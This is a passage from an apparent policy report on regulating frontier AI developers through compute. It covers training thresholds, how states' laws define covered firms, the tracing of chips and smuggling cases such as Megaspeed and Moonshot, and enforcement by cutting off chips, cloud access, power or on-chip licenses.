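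Critics also argue that training compute is hard to define. A rule would have to say whether a smaller model's total includes the compute of a larger model that wrote its training data, whether a failed run counts if the developer starts again from a saved copy, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Regulators could settle each question, but neighboring states might settle them differently, and companies would arrange their training to stay under the threshold.

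Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many dangers don't belong to any one model. A company may let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It may run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold, or combine a capable model that knows nothing about pathogens with a weak one that knows about them. They prefer bank regulation to drug approval as a precedent. Regulators approve drugs one by one because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does later. But a failure inside a bank can make a sound product risky overnight. A covered developer would therefore report regularly on any new dangerous abilities it had found, and nobody would need to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

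An obvious way to evade such a law is to split the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be easy to spot because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

A government would not need to track chips to find those firms. OpenAI's projected $9 billion for research compute in 2025 is nine times the proposed threshold, so the rule would cover OpenAI no matter how little compute GPT-5 took. The rule would work less well for developers whose accounts an American regulator cannot demand, such as foreign companies or secret state projects. For them, chip purchases and power use may be the only evidence. A regulator could also more easily expose a domestic company that hid its spending if it could compare the company's accounts with chip sellers' shipments.

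Punishment also depends on whether the developer is domestic or foreign. A legislature can punish a company with offices, bank accounts and customers in its country without restricting its access to chips, because the company can be fined there and its directors must obey the country's courts. The fines must be large enough to make compliance worthwhile, however. In the invented example of a model worth $1 billion, that took a fine of $200 million, whereas California's law on frontier models caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation. If a foreign developer can ignore fines, enforcing a company-based rule against it requires chip restrictions or some other trade sanction, just as enforcing a compute threshold does.

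Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for what to do if dangerous abilities spread to many firms far behind the frontier. Rules based on computing power have the same weakness.

### Rules that start from tested abilities

The most direct trigger for safety duties would be a dangerous ability, such as being able to help an amateur make a pathogen. Heim and Koessler agree that tests of ability track risk better than compute does, but such tests cost more, and a regulator can't run them before the model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that duties triggered by a bad test result would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. The public relies on developers for most of what it knows about these dangers, so this could be the most harmful side effect of any trigger.

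A rule of this kind also needs a way to choose which models to test. No regulator could examine every model, so it would have to start from a list of large training runs, big spenders or widely used products. Test results also come late for a government that wants to enforce its rules through chips, because by then the developer needs very few chips. Tests work better as the second stage that Heim and Koessler describe, after a cruder first screening.

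### Whom the enacted laws cover

Legislators have mostly combined these approaches. California's first bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Critics said that falling chip prices would soon bring small developers under the bill, and an amendment limited it to models that cost at least $100 million in compute. The governor vetoed it in 2024. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, kept the compute test and added a test of company revenue. New York adopted similar tests when it amended its RAISE Act in 2026, and that law takes effect on January 1, 2027. SB 315 made Illinois the third state with a law on frontier developers. The table compares the EU's test with those of California and New York.

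| Law | Compute test | Revenue test | What the tests decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Whether the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in the previous year | Compute decides who is covered; revenue decides who has the full set of duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in the previous year | Which companies count as large frontier developers |

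The EU's threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is ten times lower, equivalent to about nine days on the 32,000 H100s of the earlier example. A company that crosses it must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception. The Act also allows classification by benchmarks and other indicators, so a model below the threshold can still be covered. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, points out that this might include a model trained below the threshold with the help of a larger one that it nearly equals. The Commission can change the threshold, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the Act has no formula for doing so automatically.

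The revenue tests in California and New York move partway toward Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea, but revenue and spending can differ a lot. A developer with rich investors and no product could spend billions on training and have no revenue. California's law would still require it to publish information about its models and report serious incidents, but not to publish the safety framework required of its large competitors. A spending test would make it meet all of these requirements.

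All of these tests depend on what companies report. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical check on reported compute. None of the laws in the table takes chips away from a company that breaks it.

### Surveillance, incumbents and political control

Sastry and colleagues, who made the case for governing compute, also describe its dangers. If compute providers report on their customers, they may reveal private or commercially valuable information. Companies increasingly keep secret how much compute they used to train their flagship models, because a competitor could use that figure to estimate how much it would have to invest to match them. Information about government and military data centers is even more sensitive. A central register of chips and their locations would attract spies, and a leak could speed up the AI race, which the rules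 were meant to calm.

The best protection against intrusion is narrow scope. Sastry and colleagues would apply identity checks only to customers who directly buy very large amounts of computing time. In 2024, the computing time for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost at least about $100 million at a cloud provider's listed prices, so the checks would not affect an ordinary user or a university laboratory. This protection weakens as dangerous models come to need less compute. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s already reaches small companies and laboratories. Sastry and colleagues accept that someone might one day train a worrying model by linking ordinary gaming chips, and say governments may then need other tools. Monitoring every gaming computer would be far more intrusive than anything Belfield proposes.

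Conditional access could also protect the largest companies from competition. The five companies that own most of the world's AI compute include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop models themselves. If these companies decided which customers met the safety rules, they would be judging their own rivals. Sastry and colleagues note that providers also have a reason to let doubtful customers in, because they earn money from them. To address both problems, they propose that a regulator make the decision and the provider only carry it out.

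That leaves the regulator open to pressure from the companies it supervises. A plan published in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, would have all frontier developers belong to a self-regulatory body that makes binding rules, with appeals to a government agency and then to federal court. Critics fear that industry would capture such bodies, and the plan relies on the agency's supervision to prevent capture.

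Political misuse is harder to guard against. A president who dislikes a company's politics, or wants a favor from it, could deny it chips by repeatedly calling its safety documents incomplete. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from an advocacy group with its own plan for federal rules, claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. If so, a government can abuse its position without controlling chips, and clear legal conditions might restrain it more than the current informal process does. But denying chips would give it more power over a company than delaying a release, because it can stop the company's research as well as its next product.

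Sastry and colleagues want the statute itself to specify which controls officials may use, what information they may request and which companies they may regulate. They also call for judicial review, whistleblower protection, an inspector inside the agency and a review of the thresholds at least once a year. They would reserve compute controls for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterward.

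Courts can still be too slow. Losing chips deters better than a fine because it takes effect before the model exists, but this also means that a wrongly accused developer suffers before a judge has heard its case. At the pace of growth already described, a developer that wins after two years gets its chips back when its competitors' training runs are sixteen times as big as when it lost them. Letting developers keep training until a court rules would avoid this, but it would also let a guilty developer finish a dangerous model.

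Foreign buyers also have reason to distrust chips that could be controlled remotely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, made for the Chinese market, could be located or shut down from afar. Nvidia denied that it could, and its security chief argued publicly that no chip should have a remote off-switch because hackers could use it too. Sastry and colleagues also warn that hackers could use such switches. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so the fear concerns future chips more than those now on sale.

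Belfield's scheme doesn't need a switch, because it works by refusing the next sale. A country that depends on American chips or rents American data centers may not find this much more reassuring. Sastry and colleagues concede that denying chips to a country gives it more reason to build a supply chain without American parts. They think this would be extremely difficult, but if a country managed it, the firms that now make it possible to govern AI through compute would no longer be the only suppliers.

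## Whether regulators can find every developer training at the largest scale

Belfield's scheme and the draft treaty both assume that regulators know who holds enough chips for a large training run. An honest developer counts its own operations and reports the total. To catch one that reports nothing, a regulator has to start by looking for the hardware, and in some ways 32,000 H100s are hard to hide. At 2025 prices they cost about $1 billion. They need a building, a grid connection and as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. Researchers without legal powers have tried to trace the world's AI chips from public information, and a government that has those powers should be able to do at least as well.

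### Tracing chips from public information

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, searched company announcements, rankings of supercomputers and Epoch AI's records of notable models for AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They counted a system if it stood on one campus and had at least 1% of the computing power of the largest system of its day. They found about 500, which by their estimate hold 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. One of their checks was to compare the chips they had located with estimates of how many of each type existed:

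| AI chip | Share of existing chips that the dataset locates |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300 | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | 8–16% |
| Google TPUs | Under 4% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800 (designed for sale to China) | Under 1.5% |
| Nvidia H20 (designed for sale to China) | 0% |

The dataset has little information on chips made for the Chinese market or on those of Google, the largest single owner of AI compute. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and benefit from announcing successful projects, but Google uses its TPUs itself and has little reason to say where they are. Chinese owners may want to avoid attention from American regulators even when they imported their chips legally. Pilz and colleagues still estimate that the dataset covers 10 to 20% of China's total capacity, about the same share as for the United States.

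Pilz and colleagues had better results for the largest training runs, matching about half of the 25 largest known runs to a particular supercomputer, though they had official confirmation for only about a third. The developers had already announced all of these models, so the exercise could not test whether anyone would notice an unannounced run.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts with chip sales and divides them among buyers. It covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, and leaves out the much smaller numbers that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that revenue among the big American cloud companies, compares the result with what each company spent on equipment, and adjusts where the two disagree.

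Tracking chips by owner accounts for most of the world's AI chips, but it doesn't show where they are or which developers rent them. The five biggest owners hold about 71% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide. The remaining 29%, about 4.6 million, is enough for some 145 clusters of 32,000.

Epoch AI also studies the largest data centers individually, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists that work among the inputs to its estimates of chip ownership. Analysts follow construction in satellite images. They estimate a site's electricity use from the number and size of its cooling units, because nearly all the power that chips draw leaves the building as heat. Permits for backup generators and gas turbines provide a second estimate of the power and often name the operator.

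Estimating the number of chips at a site from its power involves a lot of guesswork. Suppose the images and permits point to 60 megawatts in total. Cooling and other loads take a share that varies from site to site, leaving 35 to 55 megawatts for the computing equipment. That would run 24,000 to 38,000 H100s, or 17,000 to 26,000 of the newer GB200s, which are equivalent to 43,000 to 66,000 H100s. A training run of 10^26 FLOP might take the owner almost four months or only about six weeks. The owner might also be training nothing and only running finished models for customers.

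Ansari notes that infrared sensors can find undeclared data centers by their heat. But regulators cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone, and no published study measures how often a power-based detector would raise a false alarm.

Scher and Thiergart propose that regulators track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings, partly because secret data centers may be hard to detect. A government could subtract the chips whose location it has confirmed from the chips manufacturers have sold to find how many it can't account for. With public information alone, it would be unable to account for 80 to 90% of the world's capacity. A government that could demand sellers' order books and owners' inventories would start with a much smaller gap.

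Order books are also incomplete, because a seller records the first buyer but not what that buyer does with the chips. The buyer's recorded country can be misleading too. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Hindustan Times that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI developer has its headquarters there. He takes this as a rough sign of how much computing power the region rents to outsiders. But Nvidia has said that customers use Singapore to centralize their invoices and that most of the goods ship elsewhere, so the figure is weak evidence of where the chips are.

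### What compute providers can see

Compute providers know much more about their customers from billing records, and Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use. This monitoring doesn't cover developers that own their chips, and nobody adds up how much a customer rents across several providers.

Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim to make it harder to split a training run across providers. Each provider would keep a running total of a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP and the warning came at a tenth of it, a customer would trigger the warning after 2.8 million H100-hours at peak 16-bit speed. With 32,000 chips at one provider, that would take less than four days. With 8,000 chips at each of four providers, it would happen at all four within 15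 days. To use 32,000 chips for 90 days without a warning, the customer would have to spread them across 25 providers, with about 1,300 at each.

A start-up renting slightly more than 1,300 chips for three months would also trigger the warning, so someone would have to sort through many harmless customers.

A know-your-customer check also identifies who is behind an account. Fedasiuk thinks such checks should be a small burden for data center operators, since they ought to know their customers already. But a developer can rent through a reseller or a new subsidiary, and if one provider turns it away, it can try another provider or another country.

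If a customer lies about its purpose, the provider can look at how the chips behave. Ansari reports that programs trained on records from MIT's Supercloud, a research computing system, recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The programs used signals such as power consumption, network traffic and how busy each chip's cores and memory were. That accuracy holds for cooperative systems, and nobody has systematically tested such programs against customers who disguise training as something else. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads a run over several providers. Scher and Thiergart, who are considering hostile governments, think jobs would be difficult to classify from outside signals such as power use, though inspectors with temporary access to the code might manage it.

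Even if customers are honest, a program that is 95% accurate would give a provider many false alarms. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and the program is equally accurate on training runs and other jobs. It would find 19 of the 20 training runs but also flag 49 of the other 980 jobs, so 72% of its alarms would be false. The provider could still check all 68 flagged customers by hand.

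A more basic problem is that the program only detects whether a job is training. Developers use much of their research compute for experiments, which are also training. To find out whether one run passed 10^26 FLOP, the provider still has to rely on chip-hours and network traffic.

### Reporting duties and whistleblowers

The United States briefly required companies to report some of this information. President Biden's 2023 order (Executive Order 14110) required the notices and test results from developers, and also made owners of very large clusters report the clusters' location and computing power. It told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities.

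The duty on cluster owners was the most useful for finding a developer who stays silent, because it applied whether or not the owner trained anything. But it missed any cluster of fewer than about 50,000 H100s, and Ansari notes that it also missed clusters with networking of 100 gigabits a second or slower.

Ansari credits the order with showing that governments can administer this kind of reporting, but concedes that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies had reason to lie. Even the first claim is generous, because the Commerce Department never finished the detailed rules. It proposed rules for foreign customers in January 2024 and for regular reports in September 2024, but had completed neither when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

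The revocation ended the developers' notices, the cluster reports and the order's backing for the identity checks. California and New York have since passed laws on frontier developers that restore part of the duty to give notice. Neither law requires companies that only own chips to report, so neither replaces the cluster reports, which had the best chance of exposing an undeclared developer.

People inside a project can reveal information that registers lack. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, and note that these methods can be used to check many kinds of claims, from how a company trained a model to how many chips a factory made. A run on 32,000 chips needs engineers, network technicians and electricians, any of whom might talk. But laws can protect an employee from dismissal far more easily in California than in a country whose government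 backs the project.

### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China during 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The range is probably this wide because there is little direct data on smuggling.

The difference between the two ends of the range matters to a regulator. If the chips were all H100s and someone gathered them together, 10,000 would take more than nine months to complete one training run of 10^26 FLOP. The 140,000 could complete about four such runs at the same time in 90 days, and 300,000 could complete nine.

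Smuggled chips may be spread among many buyers. A buyer with 2,000 H100s would need almost four years for a training run at the largest scale. Regulators therefore need to know who ended up with the chips as well as how many crossed the border.

Adding up sales would not reveal the loss of the 140,000 chips, because they were less than 1% of the H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and estimates based on analysts' guesses about each buyer can't be accurate to 1%. Chips that report their own location would help, and Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

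### Megaspeed and Kimi K3

Some restricted chips may reach Chinese developers through companies that bought them openly. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup cites a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On November 23, 2026, the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology.

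The department can list a company by administrative decision, without a court finding that it smuggled anything. If the allegations are true, though, this was hardly a failure to find the company. Officials had a suspect by 2025, and the listing came about a year after the handover to the Justice Department.

The dispute over Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, is about where it trained its models. Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the company had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". American export rules bar those chips from China.

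Others have since stated the claim more firmly. Fedasiuk told Hindustan Times that Moonshot used the Thai servers to train Kimi K3. In the remarks AsiaOne quotes, Kratsios mentioned K3 only when he separately accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable.

Hamit (2026) reported in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that Moonshot had not responded publicly by the next day. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the comments "entirely unfounded". The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *美點名「月之暗面」竊取技術 指控「蒸餾」Anthropic資料* that a Moonshot executive had earlier denied copying existing models, but the denial did not cover the servers.

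The Information, an American technology publication, gave a different account of the hardware, which Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* summarizes. It reported that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including some from the advanced Blackwell generation, to which the GB300 belongs. According to the report, Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because neither had enough, and its engineers improved the network between the separate data centers. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot used several sites. Without knowing how many chips Moonshot used and for how long, an outsider can't tell whether training K3 took more than 10^26 FLOP.

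Moonshot also looked for chips in Europe, according to four anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC, as reported in Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026). One described talks about groups of 8,000 or more Blackwell processors. Two said Moonshot mainly wanted to run its model for users, and a third knew of interest in training as well. None said Moonshot had closed a deal. If the processors matched the GB200, 8,000 of them would have about as much computing power as 20,000 H100s and could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five months.

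Under one proposal, Moonshot would have paid 30 to 50% more up front than a non-Chinese customer, because the operators and their lenders worried that Washington might later ban such deals. At the time, American rules covered chip shipments but barely covered remote use, so a European operator could have rented its chips to Moonshot without Washington's permission. A Commerce Department rule of November 16, 2026 addresses that gap.

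The US government can also investigate for itself rather than rely on press reports. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, is formally investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot have access to advanced American chips. But the public learned about K3's hardware from a White House official and anonymous informants, and only after Moonshot had unveiled the model. Regulators enforcing a rule that requires notice before training begins would need that information months earlier.

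### American, allied and Chinese developers

American regulators could find nearly every company training at this scale in the United States if they had the legal power to ask. A billion-dollar chip order involves a seller, a utility, local officials and usually lenders, and the leading developers announce their models. Regulators would be most likely to miss a firm that bought its chips for another purpose, as the hedge fund that founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek did. Requiring companies to report clusters, with a lower limit than the 2023 order set, would catch most such firms. Regulators would have more trouble checking the totals that Google and Meta report, since both companies train in their own data centers and no outside provider has records to compare.

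Regulators have less AI computing capacity to search in allied countries. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the United States hosts about 75% of AI supercomputer capacity and China 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. Developers in the European Union must already notify the European Commission when they train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and allied governments can inspect companies and buildings on their own territory. American regulators would depend on those governments to share what they find. Foreign customers who rent from smaller cloud companies in allied countries, as Moonshot reportedly tried to do, are harder to find. Regulators would find more of them by checking who really owns each customer than by searching for data centers.

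Outsiders know the names of China's leading developers, because those companies want customers and release models under their own names. They know much less about the size and location of individual training runs. Epoch AI estimates compute use for five leading developers, none of them Chinese. In 2022, Chinese institutions stopped submitting machines to the main international ranking of supercomputers, after earlier announcements had often led to American sanctions. If the middle estimate for smuggling is right, China took in enough chips in one year for several runs of 10^26 FLOP, and outsiders don't know who holds them.

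A secret Chinese state project would not notify foreign regulators or rent computing power from foreign providers, so other governments would have to rely on intelligence agencies to find it. International inspectors could help only if China let them in, and they would still have to find the undeclared chips.

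## Whether a developer that breaks the rules can be cut off

Finding a developer that trains in secret achieves little unless someone can take away its chips or stop them from running. Several parties could try: the foundry that makes the chips, the company that sells them, the provider that rents them out, the data center's landlord or utility, and whoever controls a lock built into the chip. They differ in how fast they can act and which developers they can reach.

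### Refusing to make the chips

A foundry can refuse a company's designs, and a government can order it to. In 2020 the United States barred foundries that use American equipment from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei without a license, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei has allegedly still obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A foundry knows who submitted a design, but that may not be the company that ends up with the chips.

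A refusal by a chip manufacturer such as TSMC takes effect slowly. A chip takes months to make, so the developer may still receive those already in production, and the chips in its data centers keep running. Unless the developer designs its own chips, a refusal also penalizes the wrong company. TSMC's customer is then a chip designer such as Nvidia, and TSMC can't withhold chips from just one of Nvidia's buyers.

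Google is the most important developer that a foundry could refuse directly. If TSMC refused it, Google would get no new TPUs, though it could still order Nvidia's chips unless Nvidia refused it too. The companies that rent TPUs from Google would also get no new ones, and few governments would do that much damage over a missing safety report.

### Refusing to sell new chips

Nvidia, AMD and the server makers can refuse a buyer's next order. If the buyer is abroad, the Commerce Department can force them to refuse by denying an export license or by adding the buyer to the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed. Export law does not cover a sale from Nvidia to an American data center, so forcing sellers to refuse a domestic developer would probably take a new statute.

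A developer cut off from new chips loses no computing power at first, but it falls behind as everyone else's clusters grow. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5 times a year between 2019 and early 2025. Suppose a developer's system matches the leaders' when sellers cut it off, and the developer keeps that system running without adding to it. At that growth rate, it would have 1/2.5, or 40%, of the leaders' capacity after one year and 1/2.5², or 16%, after two.

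Training runs have grown faster than the machines, partly because developers trained for longer. The table therefore includes a second growth rate, fourfold a year, which matches the doubling every six months that Sastry and colleagues reported.

| Time since the refusal | Share of leaders' capacity (growth of 2.5× a year) | Days to match a leader's 90-day run | Share of leaders' capacity (growth of 4× a year) | Days to match a leader's 90-day run |
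|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 80% | 113 | 71% | 127 |
| 1 year | 40% | 225 | 25% | 360 |
| 2 years | 16% | 563 | 6% | 1,440 |

The main weakness of refusing new chips, shown in the first row, is that it punishes a violation without stopping it. A run already under way when the sellers refuse finishes on schedule, and the developer is still close to the leaders when it does.

Smuggling also weakens the effect of a cutoff. If the leaders' capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and smugglers delivered a quarter of the chips the developer would otherwise have bought, the developer would have 55% of the leaders' capacity after one year and 37% after two. That is still a serious handicap for a company that sells access to its models and needs investors to believe it can keep up.

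Losing access to new chips would do much less to stop a developer that only wants to train one dangerous model. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed a 10^26 FLOP training run in under two days if every chip had worked on it at the useful rate assumed earlier. If models become dangerous at a fixed amount of compute, refusing new chips to a company that already has a large fleet comes too late.

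### Closing a cloud account

A compute provider can cut off a customer within hours, and Ansari rates this among the mechanisms that are ready to use. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use, it would be the fastest way to stop a training run. If the provider closed the account on day 45 of the 90-day run, the developer would have used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and would need 32,000 H100s elsewhere for the remaining 45 days. It could resume training once it found chips, unless the provider also withheld the saved copies of the half-trained model.

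A developer that was cut off would have plenty of other places to look for chips, though most of those chips are probably busy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count that found public cloud regions with GPUs in 30 countries, with about half of those regions outside the United States and China. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions push customers toward offshore providers and informal channels, where regulators see less, unless governments also offer a supervised alternative. His argument applies less to the largest runs, because he is mainly writing about models that anyone can download and because an obscure provider is unlikely to have 32,000 chips to spare. Conditional access also includes a supervised alternative, since the developer can get its account back by following the rules.

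The US government has started to regulate American chips abroad. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rules on renting chips remotely require companies to get a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would give the department explicit authority over remote rentals, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The rules and the bill target Chinese companies regardless of their safety practices, but a government would need the same kind of power to cut off a foreign developer for breaking safety rules.

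Closing accounts does nothing to Google or Meta, which train in their own data centers.

### Closing the building or its electricity

A developer that owns its chips still needs somewhere to run them. Local officials can refuse a permit for a new site, a landlord can end a lease, and a utility can disconnect the power. Cutting the power stops chips regardless of who designed them, so it would work against Google, which designs its own, as easily as against a start-up.

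Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Megaspeed lost a site this way in April 2026, when the landlord of its Malaysian data center ended its contract and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity. If that figure includes cooling, the capacity could support roughly 28,000 to 43,000 H100s, about the size of the cluster in the running example. Whatever the landlord's motives, it acted seven months before the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List. But a tenant that loses its building keeps its chips and can install them elsewhere if it finds a site with enough power.

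The data centers of Google, Amazon and Microsoft also host other customers' websites, payroll systems and hospital records, so regulators could hardly cut power to a whole campus without harming people who had broken no rule. Some operators also generate part of their own electricity with gas turbines, which a utility can't switch off.

For an American company that owns its chips, a court order would probably work better than cutting off the power. A judge can tell the company to stop a particular training run without shutting down anything else, and directors who ignored the order would risk jail for contempt. The order would not stop a developer in a country whose courts would not enforce it, and a hostile government running its own project would also control the land, power and police.

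### Locks on the chip itself

On-chip mechanisms could still work after a chip is sold, wherever it is and whoever owns it. The proposed types are location checks, meters and licenses, and only location checks are close to use.

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip replies with a message that only it could have signed, and the landmark measures the round-trip time t. The chip is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light, or about 300 kilometers per millisecond. A chip that answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is therefore at most 1,500 kilometers away, which rules out mainland China.

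A quick reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one could be caused by either distance or a congested network. A regulator would have to follow up slow replies by visiting the site or timing replies from more landmarks. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that engineers prefer this method to GPS because satellite signals are easier to fake and often can't get through data center walls.

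Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location verification on Nvidia's H100. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, a check could show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighboring data centers it is in.

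Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it or for what. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the policy research institute IAPS, treats location, user and use as separate checks. A safety regulator cares most about use, while location matters most to an exporter worried about smuggling, because a chip can be in its licensed location and still be training an unapproved model.

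A meter would address part of that problem by counting the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters for its operations, network traffic and power, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for rules against a dishonest owner, because they were built for debugging. Researchers have proposed two stronger designs, though nobody has manufactured either one. The first spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each able to halt a piece of it. At 40,000 transistors a block, 10,000 blocks would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari thinks that budget looks tight once engineers add protection against tampering. The second puts a separate guard processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to check everything that goes in or out.

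A regulator could issue each chip a signed license for a set number of operations, and the chip would slow down or stop once its meter had counted that many. Suppose every chip in the 32,000-chip cluster gets a license for 10^21 FLOP. At the useful rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, the license lasts 29 days. A developer that lost the regulator's approval on the first day of a license could complete less than a third of the 90-day run, which takes 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP per chip. Ansari describes a scheme from a RAND report in which a chip with an expired license would fall back to 1% of its normal speed. At that speed, the 90-day run would take almost 25 years.

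Licenses are the only one of these methods that could quickly stop a developer that owns its chips without cutting off its electricity or going to court. But a simple count doesn't distinguish training from inference, so a company that only runs a chatbot would use up its permits as fast as one training a model. A regulator would have to renew most permits routinely and would still need another way to find out which chips were working together on one model. Google would have to build the lock into its own TPUs, which it would do only if a law required it. A lock designed today would not affect the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that designers had sold by the end of 2025.

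### How close the mechanisms are to use

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware: seven for monitoring, six for verifying a developer's claims and seven for enforcement. He assigned each mechanism one of four readiness grades, or two where versions of the same idea differ.

| Grade | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working system or functional prototype exists | Cloud billing records, closing cloud accounts, export controls, physical inspection |
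| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registers, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Technically plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of how a model was trained, off-switches, licenses enforced by the chip |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several parties sign, on-chip limits on links between chips |

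Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty between rivals would most need are the least mature. Metering, off-switches and proof of training (records that let an inspector replay parts of a run and check them against the developer's account) all need years of research. But physical inspection, which he counts as part of the core of a treaty, is ready now. Domestic regulators can already do much of what he thinks they need, because cloud providers in their territory can report on customers and cut them off. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, not the result of tests or a survey of experts, and he notes that secret projects may be further along.

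Ansari argues that a lock doesn't have to be unbreakable, because different attackers have different means. A company trying to avoid paperwork would mostly look for software flaws, many of which existing techniques can deal with. A rich criminal group might tamper with individual chips. A state laboratory could defeat the protection on a chip in its possession, but doing so for thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. Ansari worries more that a state could plant a flaw during design or manufacture that ended up in every chip. He would settle for locks that make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and criminals, and that leave traces an inspector could find if a state tampered with them.

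Governments may lose the power to require on-chip locks before the locks are ready. Ansari uses an estimate that the locks would take five and a half to eight years to go from the start of development to wide use, so work that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. Governments can insist on the locks because chip manufacturing is concentrated, and he thinks that concentration could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. Those dates are rough guesses, but if the pessimistic one is right, even the fastest program would finish just as governments lost that power.

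### The Chip Security Act

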